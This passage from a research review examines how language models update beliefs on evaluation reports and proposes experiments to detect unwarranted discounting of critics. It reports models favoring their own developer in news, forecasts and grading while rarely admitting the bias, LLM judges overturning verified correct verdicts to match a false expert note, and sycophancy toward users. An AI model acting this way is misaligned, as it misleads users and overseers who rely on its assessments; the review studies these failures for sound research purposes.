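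The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a coherent reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which is entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.80 will on average gain 0.06 more (or lose 0.06 less) than one that starts at 0.20.

He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question. The models forecast real events, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The table shows the scores when each model reasoned alone and without special instructions. All the scores differ significantly from zero except GPT-4o's for forecasts.

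| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.002 | +0.067 | +0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.021 | +0.050 | +0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.034 | +0.116 | +0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.076 | +0.121 | +0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.035 | +0.142 | +0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.018 | +0.104 | +0.082 |

The researchers repeated the test with one prompt that encouraged critical thinking and another that told the models to stick to their prior beliefs. Across all three conditions, 51 of the 54 scores for models reasoning alone were positive. The three negative scores all came from paper decisions under the prompt to stick to prior beliefs, which is the opposite of what that prompt should produce. The critical-thinking prompt made almost no difference overall, with an average score of 0.072, against 0.075 with neither prompt.

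Debate gave less consistent results. When a model argued with a copy of itself about forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. For paper decisions, all 18 were positive, 11 of them significantly.

These scores describe a single step of reasoning, so the drift can accumulate over several steps. The average score for forecasts was 0.037 when models reasoned alone. At that rate, a gap of 0.60 between two starting beliefs would widen to about 0.72 over five steps. Forecasts tended to be less accurate in the conditions where scores were further from zero, although this correlation doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors. He and colleagues did not find the same relationship for paper decisions, and suggest that conference decisions are too noisy to be a good measure of accuracy.

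A positive Martingale Score can have causes other than faulty reasoning. The readers described earlier, with priors of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90, applied Bayes' rule correctly but put only 0.60 trust in an evaluator that was sound. Their average changes of belief give a score of about 0.04, close to the models' average for forecasts. A model may also begin cautiously and commit to an answer only at the end, which would look like growing confidence even if it had favored the same answer throughout.

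The experiment concerned what models do while thinking, and He and colleagues left how models respond to new outside evidence for later work. Their scores therefore don't measure whether a model would resist an evaluation report.

### When new data arrive

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of entrenchment when models received experimental results. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) had to find the best option in a large set, such as the combination of chemicals that made a reaction work best. In each of ten rounds, they proposed a few experiments and received the real results from published data.

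After each round, another language model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the tested model gave to each ingredient being in the best combination. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.76. They measured beliefs on six of their seven datasets, leaving out one whose options were too hard to separate.

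The Martingale Score was negative in every round, so high beliefs tended to fall and low ones to rise. All five models overreacted to new data on all six datasets. Their beliefs changed about three times as much after the first batch of results as in later rounds, so the first results seem to have replaced much of their initial beliefs.

A second measure gave the same answer. It compares how much beliefs move, measured by the squared change, with how much uncertainty falls. For a coherent reader, the two are equal on average. For example, before the sound evaluator's report, a reader with a belief of 0.30 has an uncertainty of 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21. The reader can expect the report to reduce this by 0.10, which is also the expected squared change in belief. The models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, as happens when a reader swings back and forth without learning much.

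Prior knowledge did not make the models resist results that contradicted it. Akke and colleagues ran each task with the real chemical names, with generic labels and chemical descriptions, and in a disguised version with options such as cars and birds. The models overreacted to results in all three versions.

Akke and colleagues also found a fault in the Martingale Score. If a reading of a belief is too high by chance, the starting belief looks too high and the next change looks too low, which pushes the slope down. For a coherent reader, the slope becomes:

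−(variance of the reading error) / (variance of the beliefs + variance of the reading error)

If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and reading errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, a coherent reader will score −0.04. Akke and colleagues removed this bias by using the reading from one round earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the next change. In a simulation of a coherent reader, the correction brought the score from −0.035 to 0.002. The earlier experiment by He and colleagues did not include this correction, but reading errors lower the score, so they can't explain its positive scores.

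A model can also look stubborn for reasons other than attachment to a belief. In Akke and colleagues' study, 92% of the models' reasoning traces stated an intention to explore, yet the models chose experiments much like those listed in the prompt. They explored much more when the researchers removed the list and gave them access to the results only through a statistical tool. Someone who saw only the original choices might have concluded that the models were defending a theory.

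Newer models overreacted too. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a gene. They then revealed up to 16 related experimental results one at a time, and after each one the model gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. On average, every model became more confident after supporting results and less confident after opposing ones, so the models did not simply ignore unwelcome evidence.

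The updates were too large, though. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each update with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. They summarized this as a slope, which is 1 if updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. With a slope of 0.5, a model that treated a result as having a likelihood ratio of 8 should have used the square root of 8, about 2.8. Starting from a probability of 0.30, it would have moved to 0.77 when the evidence justified only 0.55.

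This slope averages over results that agree with a model's current view and results that don't. A model that gave agreeing results three times the weight they deserve and disagreeing results twice as much as they deserve would overreact to both and still favor its current view.

Akke and colleagues suggest that models become more entrenched in their views when they reason without new data and overreact when they receive it. That would reconcile the findings, but the studies also used different models and different tasks. Testing the same models on the same questions with and without new data would show which difference mattered.

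### Judges that gave in to a false verdict

An evaluation report usually includes a conclusion as well as data, and models can give that conclusion too much weight. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. The judges could read a full record of the agent's work and check the outcome with tools, for example by running code or querying a database.

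Each judge first assessed every piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed each piece three more times, with an added sentence saying that a fictitious domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The table pools the results from about 980 pieces of work per judge.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
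|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. If the note had appeared only when the judge's first verdict was correct, Opus's accuracy would have dropped to 47.0%.

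A judge that found the evidence unclear could reasonably defer to an expert, so an overturned verdict is not always a mistake in reasoning. Without the note, the judges were wrong about a quarter of the time or more, and a real domain expert might do better. The judges also had no way of knowing that the researchers had written each note to contradict them.

Deferring to an expert is much harder to justify when the judge has already checked the facts. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without an expert's note reporting failure, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and was 99% confident of success. With the note, it ran similar checks, found the same 200 records, and ruled the task a failure with 70% confidence. If these figures are probabilities, the odds of success fell from 99:1 to 3:7. To justify that drop, the expert would have to report failure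 231 times as often for failed work as for successful work (a likelihood ratio of 231). The judge had no evidence that the expert was that reliable.

The two Claude models most often erred by investigating properly, reaching the right conclusion and then overriding it to agree with the note. This happened in 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's. The other two judges more often invented a reason to change their verdict or stopped investigating too soon. A panel of three language models, including Opus, classified the errors, so these shares are less certain than the number of reversals.

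The judges were swayed less by a weaker note, as they should have been. A hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the expert's confident remark. Still, 11% is a lot for a remark with so little support.

Warning the judge made it rely less on earlier reviews, but no better at telling good reviews from bad ones. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. Harmful reversals fell from 18% to 5%, but helpful ones also fell, from 30% to 12%. The researchers knew what kind of note the judge would receive when they wrote the warning, so a general warning might work less well.

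### News stories about a model's own developer

A model that readily accepts an expert's verdict might still resist bad news about its developer. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. The 25 prompts included questions such as whether a story was accurate, how badly it reflected on the company and whether the user should cancel a subscription. Other language models scored how favorable each answer was to the company.

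Comparing these scores directly would be misleading because some models are more favorable to every company and some companies have milder scandals. Finke and Casper therefore estimated separate effects for the model, the story, the prompt and the scoring model. After accounting for these effects, they measured partiality, which is how much more favorably a company's models discuss stories about that company. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model is entirely favorable to its own company and entirely unfavorable to the others.

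| Company | Partiality | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | Grok 4.20 +0.183, Grok Build 0.1 +0.130, Grok 4.3 +0.130 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | V3.2 +0.133, R1 +0.065, V4 Pro +0.048 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | Claude Sonnet 4 +0.057, Sonnet 4.6 +0.047, Opus 4.7 +0.037 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | gpt-oss-120b +0.047, GPT-4o +0.032, GPT-5.5 +0.031 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | Qwen3 235B +0.015, Qwen3.6 Plus −0.001, Qwen3.6 Flash −0.003 |
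| Meta | −0.003 | Llama 4 Maverick +0.017, Llama 3.3 70B −0.007, Llama 3 70B −0.026 |
| Google | −0.011 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.000, Gemini 2.0 Flash −0.009, Gemma 4 31B −0.025 |

The results for the first four companies were highly significant, and those for the other three were not. xAI's partiality was about 0.6 points on the five-point scoring scale, and OpenAI's was about 0.14. Gemma 4 was slightly harder on Google than on other companies, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.046 to −0.005) excludes zero. With 21 models, though, one such result could easily be chance.

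For each of the four companies whose models showed a significant effect, the newest model was the least partial. Finke and Casper caution that newer models may simply be better at recognizing a test, and most differences between models from the same company were within the margin of error.

The experiment doesn't show why the models were biased. Finke and Casper consider whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident, or trained models that developed a goal of protecting their developer. An accidental cause could be as simple as training a model on text by the company's employees. The model might then rate the company's scandals as less serious without any intent to deceive.

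Two Claude models sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and that the user should treat their analysis with skepticism. None of the other models did this. Disclosure helps users decide whether to discount an answer, but Claude's answers were still biased on average.

### Forecasts and grades that depend on a company's name

A model might know more about its own developer than about other companies, which complicates any comparison of news stories. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the company named. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. One user's choice of company doesn't affect the whole market, so a coherent model should give the same probability whichever company the user names.

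Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The pattern was the same when a user quoted a tweet criticizing language models, tagged one AI company, and asked whether any company would use such models to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks). It was similar when a user was deciding whether to leave a job for a less interesting one at another company and asked for research on how much interesting work matters.

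Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in the investment question but rarely admitted that its probability estimate was biased. A reader who saw only that the conflict was mentioned could have accepted the estimate without adjusting for bias.

In another test, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labeled Claude Opus 3 than to those labeled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

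Whether a model favors its developer depends on the task. GPT models did not favor OpenAI in the forecasts, favored it slightly in Finke and Casper's news stories, and favored it in half of the grading tests. Google's models did not favor Google in the news stories or the forecasts. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude and so were more likely to find Claude's biases. A model that showed no bias may also have no preference between companies, rather than being better at keeping its preferences out of its answers.

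Brown and colleagues suggest that one of their judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may also have favored its own work. Sonnet had produced the work in two of the five datasets, and false notes there overturned only 3% and 18% of its correct verdicts, compared with 37% and 39% of Opus's. If Sonnet did favor its own work, it should have resisted false notes of failure on those datasets more than false notes of success, but these rates combine both kinds of note.

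### The evaluator and the result together

None of these experiments varied both the evaluator's reputation and the direction of the result, so they can't show whether a model discounts a result because it conflicts with the model's assumptions about the evaluator.

Brown and colleagues varied the two separately. In one experiment, Sonnet read a note saying that a failed piece of work contained certain kinds of error. When the note came from a domain expert, Sonnet accepted 80% of the errors it had not already marked. The figure was 62% with no source named, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier language-model judge. Every note in this comparison was unfavorable, so the results don't show whether the ranking would hold for praise.

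In the other experiment, the source was always a domain expert and only the expert's verdict changed. False notes of failure overturned more of the judges' correct verdicts than false notes of success on four of the five datasets (53% against 14% on web research, for example). On the fifth, a set of software repairs, false notes of success overturned more (36% against 21%). Some of this difference may be reasonable. An expert who reports a failure may have found a defect that the judge missed, but an expert's assurance can't remove a defect that the judge has already found. Because the source never changed, the difference doesn't show how judges treat evaluators they suspect of bias.

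Combining two such experiments would not fill the gap. Suppose one model discounts only the critic's "flaw" reports, while another discounts everything the critic reports. Both move from 0.30 to 0.41 after the critic reports "flaw". After "no flaw", the first correctly drops to 0.09, but the second drops only to 0.21. An experiment that used only "flaw" reports would show no difference between the two models, although the first applies a warranted discount and the second also underweights good evidence. Tijdink and colleagues could look for this difference in psychiatrists because they varied both the funding and the outcome of the same trial.

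The closest evidence of a model doubting an unwelcome report comes from Finke and Casper, who searched models' answers about news stories for signs that the model suspected a story was made up. Anthropic's models suspected this in 22% of their answers about Anthropic (501 of 2,304) and 9% of those about other companies (200 of 2,340). They may have doubted the stories because they were unfavorable to their developer. But the stories about Anthropic may also have been more recent or harder to believe, and the count doesn't include other companies' models reading the same stories. Adjusting for each model's training data cutoff barely changed Anthropic's overall partiality (0.045 instead of 0.047), but the researchers did not make that adjustment for the suspicions.

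Several of the 25 prompts asked directly whether the author was fair or biased against the company. The main analysis combined these with the other prompts, and the experiment included no favorable stories by the same authors for comparison. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model rates an author as less trustworthy for criticizing its developer or would have given that author a low rating anyway.

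Germani and Spitale paired sources with opinions the models didn't expect from them. Test results differ from opinions, though, because the reader has to decide whether the evaluator found what it reports.

The other findings limit what we can assume about the untested case, in which a model has reason to suspect the source. Some models overreacted to experimental data, so language models don't generally resist new evidence, but those models had no reason to suspect whoever produced the data. The judges in Brown and colleagues' study often abandoned a correct verdict in favor of one from an expert they had no reason to distrust. They might have dismissed an evaluator with a bad reputation just as quickly, or they might have deferred to that evaluator too.

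## Tests of a model's answers that could reveal unwarranted discounting

A source-swap test can show that a model updates less on a critic's report than on the same report from a public institute, but a rational reader who distrusts the critic would also update less. To identify an unwarranted discount, researchers need to know how much the model should have updated, given its beliefs about the evaluator.

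Researchers can ask a model for the probabilities behind its judgment and check whether they are consistent. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) did this in *BASIL* to study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence if the outcome was true and if it was false, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the first three answers determine what the fourth should be. This check works even when nobody knows the correct answer.

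Atwell and colleagues then added an opinion from the user or another person and asked for the final probability again. Their benchmark accounted for the evidence but not the opinion, so it gave a model no credit for treating an informed opinion as evidence. A test of how models treat evaluators has to include the evaluator's reporting rates in the benchmark.

### The crossed experiment

The experiment uses invented systems and reports that are identical except for the evaluator's name and the result. Each conversation has five steps:

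1. The researchers tell the model how common the flaw is among similar systems, either 30 in 100 or 70 in 100, and ask how likely it is that this system has the flaw.
2. They name the evaluator and ask how many of 100 flawed systems, and how many of 100 sound ones, it would report as flawed.
3. They show the model the report.
4. They ask again how likely it is that the system has the flaw.
5. They calculate the probability implied by the model's answers in steps 1 and 2, and compare it with the answer in step 4.

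The questions about the evaluator have to come before the result, so that the model can't choose reporting rates to suit it.

Three evaluators, two results and two starting probabilities give 12 conditions, which the researchers assign at random. The table shows the correct final probabilities for a model that describes the evaluators with the rates used earlier. In the real experiment, these benchmark probabilities would come from each model's own answers.

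| Evaluator | From 0.30, "flaw" | From 0.30, "no flaw" | From 0.70, "flaw" | From 0.70, "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound institute | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Developer that hides half its "flaw" results | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Critic who turns half the clean results into "flaw" | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and estimates that the critic reports "flaw" for 90 of 100 flawed systems and 55 of 100 sound ones. The likelihood ratio of a "flaw" report is 0.90/0.55, or 1.64, so the model should move to 0.41. It says 0.33 instead. The best way to measure the shortfall is in log odds (the logarithm of the odds), because a report with a given likelihood ratio adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the starting probability:

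share of warranted movement = (log odds after − log odds before) / log of the likelihood ratio

The log odds rose by 0.14, but the model's own figures warranted a rise of 0.49, so the model updated by 28% of the warranted amount.

### What the other conditions add

This one shortfall could have several causes, but they would produce different patterns across the 12 conditions.

| Reports that move the model too little | Likely explanation |
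|---|---|
| All reports from all evaluators | The model underreacts to evidence in general |
| Any evaluator's reports that contradict the starting probability | It gives its first estimate too much weight |
| "Flaw" reports from all evaluators, at both starting probabilities | It resists bad news about the system |
| All of the critic's reports | It trusts the critic less than its stated rates imply |
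| The critic's reports that contradict the starting probability | It doubts the critic mainly when the critic disagrees with it |

For example, a model that makes 28% of the warranted movement after every report from the critic would fall from 0.30 to 0.22 after "no flaw". If it falls to 0.09, it accepts the critic's good news in full and discounts only the bad news. Researchers can then use the conditions that start at 0.70 to tell whether the model resists "flaw" reports specifically or any report that contradicts its initial view. They can also repeat the experiment with the system attributed to different companies to find out whether the model is protecting its own developer.

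Comparing evaluators matters even when a model's answers about the critic look perfect. Suppose a model updates twice as far as it should after the institute's reports and exactly as far as it should after the critic's. It overreacts to evidence in general, and its extra distrust of the critic happens to cancel this out. Atwell and colleagues found a similar effect with sycophancy. When a model had underreacted to the evidence, pressure from the user usually moved its answer closer to the correct one, but for the wrong reason.

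A single answer of 0.33 where 0.41 was correct would be weak evidence of unwarranted discounting, because models' stated probabilities are often inconsistent even without a suspect source. In Atwell and colleagues' study, before anyone had offered an opinion, the final probabilities had a root-mean-square error against the benchmark of 0.20 for GPT-4o mini and 0.45 for a small Mistral model. Researchers therefore need many reports per condition, and should check whether the answers fall further below the correct values for one evaluator than for another.

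The share is also unreliable when the warranted movement is close to zero. If a model estimates that the critic reports "flaw" for 90% of flawed systems and 89% of sound ones, dividing by the tiny warranted movement turns a trivial error into a very large share. A safer method is to plot the actual movement against the warranted movement for all reports and compare the slopes for different evaluators. Researchers also have to decide in advance how to treat answers of exactly 0 or 1, because their log odds are infinite.

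### Ruling out bad arithmetic

A model may miss 0.41 because it can't do the calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with an invented set of eight protein types. The prompt gave the models every probability they needed to identify a sample's type from up to six experiments. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models were inaccurate, and their final probability for the correct type was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal reader who chose its own experiments. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact probabilities, and their remaining mistakes were mostly numerical slips.

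Researchers can separate poor arithmetic from distrust by giving the model the same problem with a machine in place of the evaluator. For instance, a machine lights a red lamp for 90 of 100 flawed parts and 55 of 100 sound ones, and the model estimates the probability that a part is flawed when the lamp is red. If the model answers 0.41 for the machine but 0.33 for a critic with the same rates, it can do the calculation but isn't applying it to the critic.

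The reasoning setting may also affect whether a bias appears at all. A model that has just stated two rates and has time to reason may recognize a textbook problem and solve it. Someone who pastes a critic's report into a chat and asks for a quick opinion gives the model neither the rates nor a reason to calculate. A model that shows no bias in the careful version of the experiment may still show it in ordinary use, so researchers should test both conditions.

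### One conversation or several

Asking all the questions in one conversation keeps the earlier answers in the model's context, which can make its later ones more consistent. Filbry and colleagues measured this effect with questions about future events. They looked for sets of answers that would guarantee a loss to anyone who bet on them. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. For example, if exactly one of two outcomes must happen, someone who gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns 1.

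When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, nearly every combination of model and type of inconsistency produced a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions together, the share of scenarios fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Separate conversations would produce many inconsistencies that have nothing to do with the critic. A single conversation avoids most of them, but the early questions about the evaluator may prompt the model to be fairer than it would otherwise be. A sensible compromise is to use single conversations for the main experiment and add a group in which the model reads the report without answering those questions first. If the model's final answers are lower in that group than in the main experiment after the critic's reports, but not after the institute's, the early questions were making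 the model discount the critic's reports less.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists have a simpler measure for how much people respond to advice. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the adviser, 1 for someone who adopts the advice, and 0.5 for someone who moves halfway towards it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that participants tend to stick too closely to their own first estimates. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), how much people discount advice depends on their own knowledge and uncertainty, the stakes, and how expert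 they think the adviser is.

The measure suits reports that give a score. The reader who expected a score of 70 and saw the developer report 90 should have moved 58% of the way to the reported score, a weight of 0.58, and ended up at about 82. A model that ended up at 76 would have a weight of 0.30, roughly half of what the evidence warranted. Researchers can call 0.30 too low only because they know the correct weight in this case, and the same weight could be right for a developer whose scores were less predictable.

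A known bias makes the weight of advice harder to interpret. If the same developer reported 72, the reader would subtract the expected bias of 5 points, get 67 and lower the estimate from 70 to about 68. The weight of advice is then −1.2, because the estimate moved away from the reported score. An analysis that treated negative weights as mistakes would misclassify this correct response.

The measure also works badly for yes-or-no reports. If researchers treat "flaw" as advice to believe in the flaw with a probability of 1, the correct weight for the critic's report is 0.16 for a reader who starts at 0.30 and 0.31 for one who starts at 0.70, even though the report is equally strong evidence for both. The crossed experiment uses log odds for this reason.

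### Rating the methods with the result hidden

A model might discount a report by finding fault with its methods. To test for this, researchers can ask a model to rate the methods of a report with the result removed, then show the complete report to the same model in a new conversation and ask for the rating again. The new conversation matters because a model that could see its first rating might repeat it.

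The tester has to ask the model to rate only the written design. If the rating also covered how the evaluator carried out the test, joint updating could explain a lower rating, as it could for the scientists in Koehler's experiment. Suppose a model rates a design 7 out of 10 when the result is hidden, 7 when the result is "no flaw" and 5 when it is "flaw". The drop to 5 is unwarranted, because the design is the same. If the rating falls only when the report comes from a critic, the evaluator's identity has also contributed to the drop.

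The researchers should use believable results in the evaluation reports they give the model. If a test flags all 500 systems, a reader can reasonably suspect that it is broken, even if its description looked fine beforehand.

An unwelcome result may also lead a model to examine the methods more closely and find a real fault. Researchers can check this by showing the criticisms the model made after seeing "flaw" to another copy that has seen only the methods. If that copy agrees that the faults are serious, the lower rating was probably justified, although the model may still be examining welcome results less carefully. If the copy dismisses most of the criticisms, the result probably influenced them.

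### Making a report rarer

A model that responds too little to a critic may distrust the critic's account of how it produces its reports, or it may believe the account but still underweight the evidence. Researchers can tell these apart with Noor and Yang's homogeneity condition, under which a reader responds the same way to a report when it becomes rarer but its likelihood ratio stays the same. A reader who distrusts the account violates this condition.

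To use this as a test, researchers can describe an evaluator that tests every system but publishes all, half or one in ten of the results, chosen by lottery. Publishing fewer results makes a "flaw" report rarer but leaves its likelihood ratio at 8. The table shows how three readers who start at 0.30 would respond. The first reader fully trusts the evaluator. The second reader also fully trusts it but moves only half as far in log odds as a reader should. The third reader has a trust of 0.80 and suspects the report comes from a prankster who posts "flaw" half the time under the evaluator's name.

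| Share of results published | Probability of a "flaw" report (flawed, sound) | Full trust | Half the warranted movement | Trust of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Half | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| One in ten | 0.08, 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

If the researchers had used only the evaluator that publishes half its results, they could hardly have distinguished the distrustful reader (0.56) from the one who underweights evidence (0.55). Only the distrustful reader's answers change across the three rows.

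The size of the change is also evidence of what the reader suspects. A researcher can calculate from the answers 0.64 and 0.39 that the suspected process must report "flaw" about equally often for flawed and sound systems. Noor and Yang prove more generally that if making reports rarer always pulls a reader back towards its starting belief, the process it suspects is uninformative. They also prove that distrust can't make a reader respond more strongly to rarer reports in every case, so if a model consistently did so, something other than distrust would have to explain it.

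The test can miss some kinds of distrust. Suppose a model suspects that the evaluator holds the lottery as stated but replaces the test with a coin toss. Publishing fewer results would then make real and coin-toss reports rarer by the same factor. With a trust of 0.80, the model would answer 0.64 in every row and look like a reader who underweights evidence. Noor and Yang's result doesn't cover this case, because the suspected process changes with the stated one. A model may also trust an evaluator less simply because it publishes only one result in ten. The researchers should therefore give the same reason for the lottery in every version, such as a limit on how many reports a regulator will accept.

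Rarity can also affect a model's answers when it has no source to distrust. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested base models by giving them short statements, such as a person's taste in books, and measuring how these changed the log odds of related ones, such as the person's favorite author. It compared the measured changes with those implied by the models' own probabilities. All the models updated too little. For the ten models listed in detail, the slope of measured against implied change was between 0.30 and 0.48, when 1 would be correct. The slope was lower when the evidence was less probable. Researchers should therefore repeat the rarity test with the machine and its red lamp. If the model's answers fall there as well, rarity is affecting the calculation, and distrust of the evaluator isn't needed to explain the drop.

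### Checking for predictable updates

Researchers can also check whether a model's beliefs drift in a predictable direction, as He and colleagues did with the Martingale Score. This check doesn't distinguish distrust from misweighting.

The reader with a trust of 0.60 who suspected the sound evaluator of tossing a coin applied Bayes' rule correctly, but her estimate still fell from 0.30 to an average of 0.27. If a reader trusted the evaluator but updated half as far as he should, his estimate would fall to 0.29, which looks much the same.

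Distrust can also push beliefs in one direction, whatever the reader believed at first. A reader with a trust of 0.60 who suspects that the evaluator always reports "no flaw" will discount reassuring reports and accept alarming ones in full. If the evaluator is in fact sound, this reader's belief that the system has a flaw will rise from 0.30 to an average of 0.37. An observer might attribute the rise to prejudice against the company that built the system, but it comes from a mistaken suspicion about the evaluator.

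The check becomes more useful if researchers also ask the model how likely each result is before showing it. The beliefs of the reader who suspected a coin toss wouldn't drift if "flaw" reports came as often as she expected. The reader who moves half as far expected the true rate of 31%, but his beliefs drift anyway, which reveals his error. Researchers can detect this error only if they ask for the same kind of prior probabilities that the crossed experiment needs.

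### Consulting a copy that lacks the information

Telling a model to ignore an evaluator's name or a result may not work. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Christian and Mazor tested whether models can work out what they would have said without a piece of information. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender, and measured each answer as the log odds of "yes" against "no".

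GPT-4.1's answers when given a person's race and gender differed by 3.85 on average from its answers without that information. When the researchers told it to estimate what it would have said without the information, the difference grew to 9.24. When they instead put a redacted version of the case in the same conversation and asked the model to consider only that version, the difference was 7.25. These instructions often reduced the bias for or against particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from the ones the model gave when it didn't have the information.

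Christian and Mazor then let the models send a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves, a method they call self-blinding. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in only 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. But when the researchers supplied the copy's answer, both models usually followed it. The differences between groups fell below the level seen with no instruction, and neither model remained significantly biased for or against any group.

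The researchers also tested 60 disputes between the user and another person. GPT-4.1 favored the user by 9.34 in log odds. When told not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favored the other person by 5.94. When GPT-4.1 could see the verdict of a copy that didn't know which person was the user, it accepted the verdict 83% of the time if the verdict favored the user and 76% if it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The model may instead have combined the copy's verdict with its own view of the dispute, which was already biased towards the user, without recognizing the bias.

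A copy of the model that can't see the evaluator's name would not give the right answer for an evaluation report, because the evaluator's identity is relevant. If the correct figure is 0.77 for the sound evaluator's report and 0.41 for the critic's, a reader who can't tell who wrote the report should answer 0.53. In the decisions Christian and Mazor studied, the blinded answer could serve as the standard because race and gender were irrelevant.

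A better use of self-blinding is to hide the result from the copy, which sees only the evaluator's name and methods. The copy estimates how often that evaluator reports "flaw" for flawed and for sound systems, and the original model must use these rates to interpret the report. If the copy gives 0.90 and 0.55, the answer should be 0.41. The original model can't adjust the rates to suit the result unless it overrides the copy, and researchers can see when it does. A model that keeps the copy's rates after "no flaw" but replaces them with harsher ones after "flaw" is discounting the critic's bad news after seeing it.

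### Invented evaluators and meaningless names

The crossed experiment can't detect a prejudice that the model applies consistently. If a model estimates that a careful critic reports "flaw" for 95% of flawed systems and 93% of sound ones, a "flaw" report will hardly change its probability that the system is flawed, and its answers will still be coherent.

To detect such a prejudice, researchers can invent evaluators and state their track records, as Bo and colleagues did with their predictors. The prompt might state that an evaluator has flagged 900 of 1,000 flawed systems and 1,100 of 2,000 sound ones, and different versions might call the evaluator a campaign group, a public institute or a developer. With a record this long, the label should barely affect the answer, so a model that gives 0.41 for the institute and 0.33 for the campaign group has given the label too much weight. A short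 record would leave more room for reasonable disagreement. The prompt should also specify that the earlier systems mattered as much to the evaluator as this one does, since an evaluator may report honestly only when little is at stake.

A model may have learned a great deal about real organizations in training, so tests with invented evaluators can't show how it treats real ones. Researchers who use real names should first check that the model recognizes them. Otherwise, a small effect could mean either that the model is fair or that it doesn't recognize the organization.

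Naming any evaluator might change a model's answer, even if the model has never seen the name. The experiment therefore needs some reports with no evaluator named and some with an invented name. Suppose a model answers 0.60 with no name, 0.50 with an invented name and 0.49 with the critic's name. The invented name alone produces 0.10 of the 0.11 drop, so comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly suggest strong distrust of critics. Several invented names are better than one, because they show how much the answer varies when only a meaningless name changes.

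Atwell and colleagues' study shows how much such a comparison can matter. For GPT-4o mini, stating the user's opinion raised the log odds by 0.40, but attributing the same opinion to another person raised them by 0.32, so only 0.08 of the rise came from the opinion being the user's. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, another person's opinion had a slightly negative effect, so all of the rise came from the opinion being the user's.

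### Wording and repeated questions

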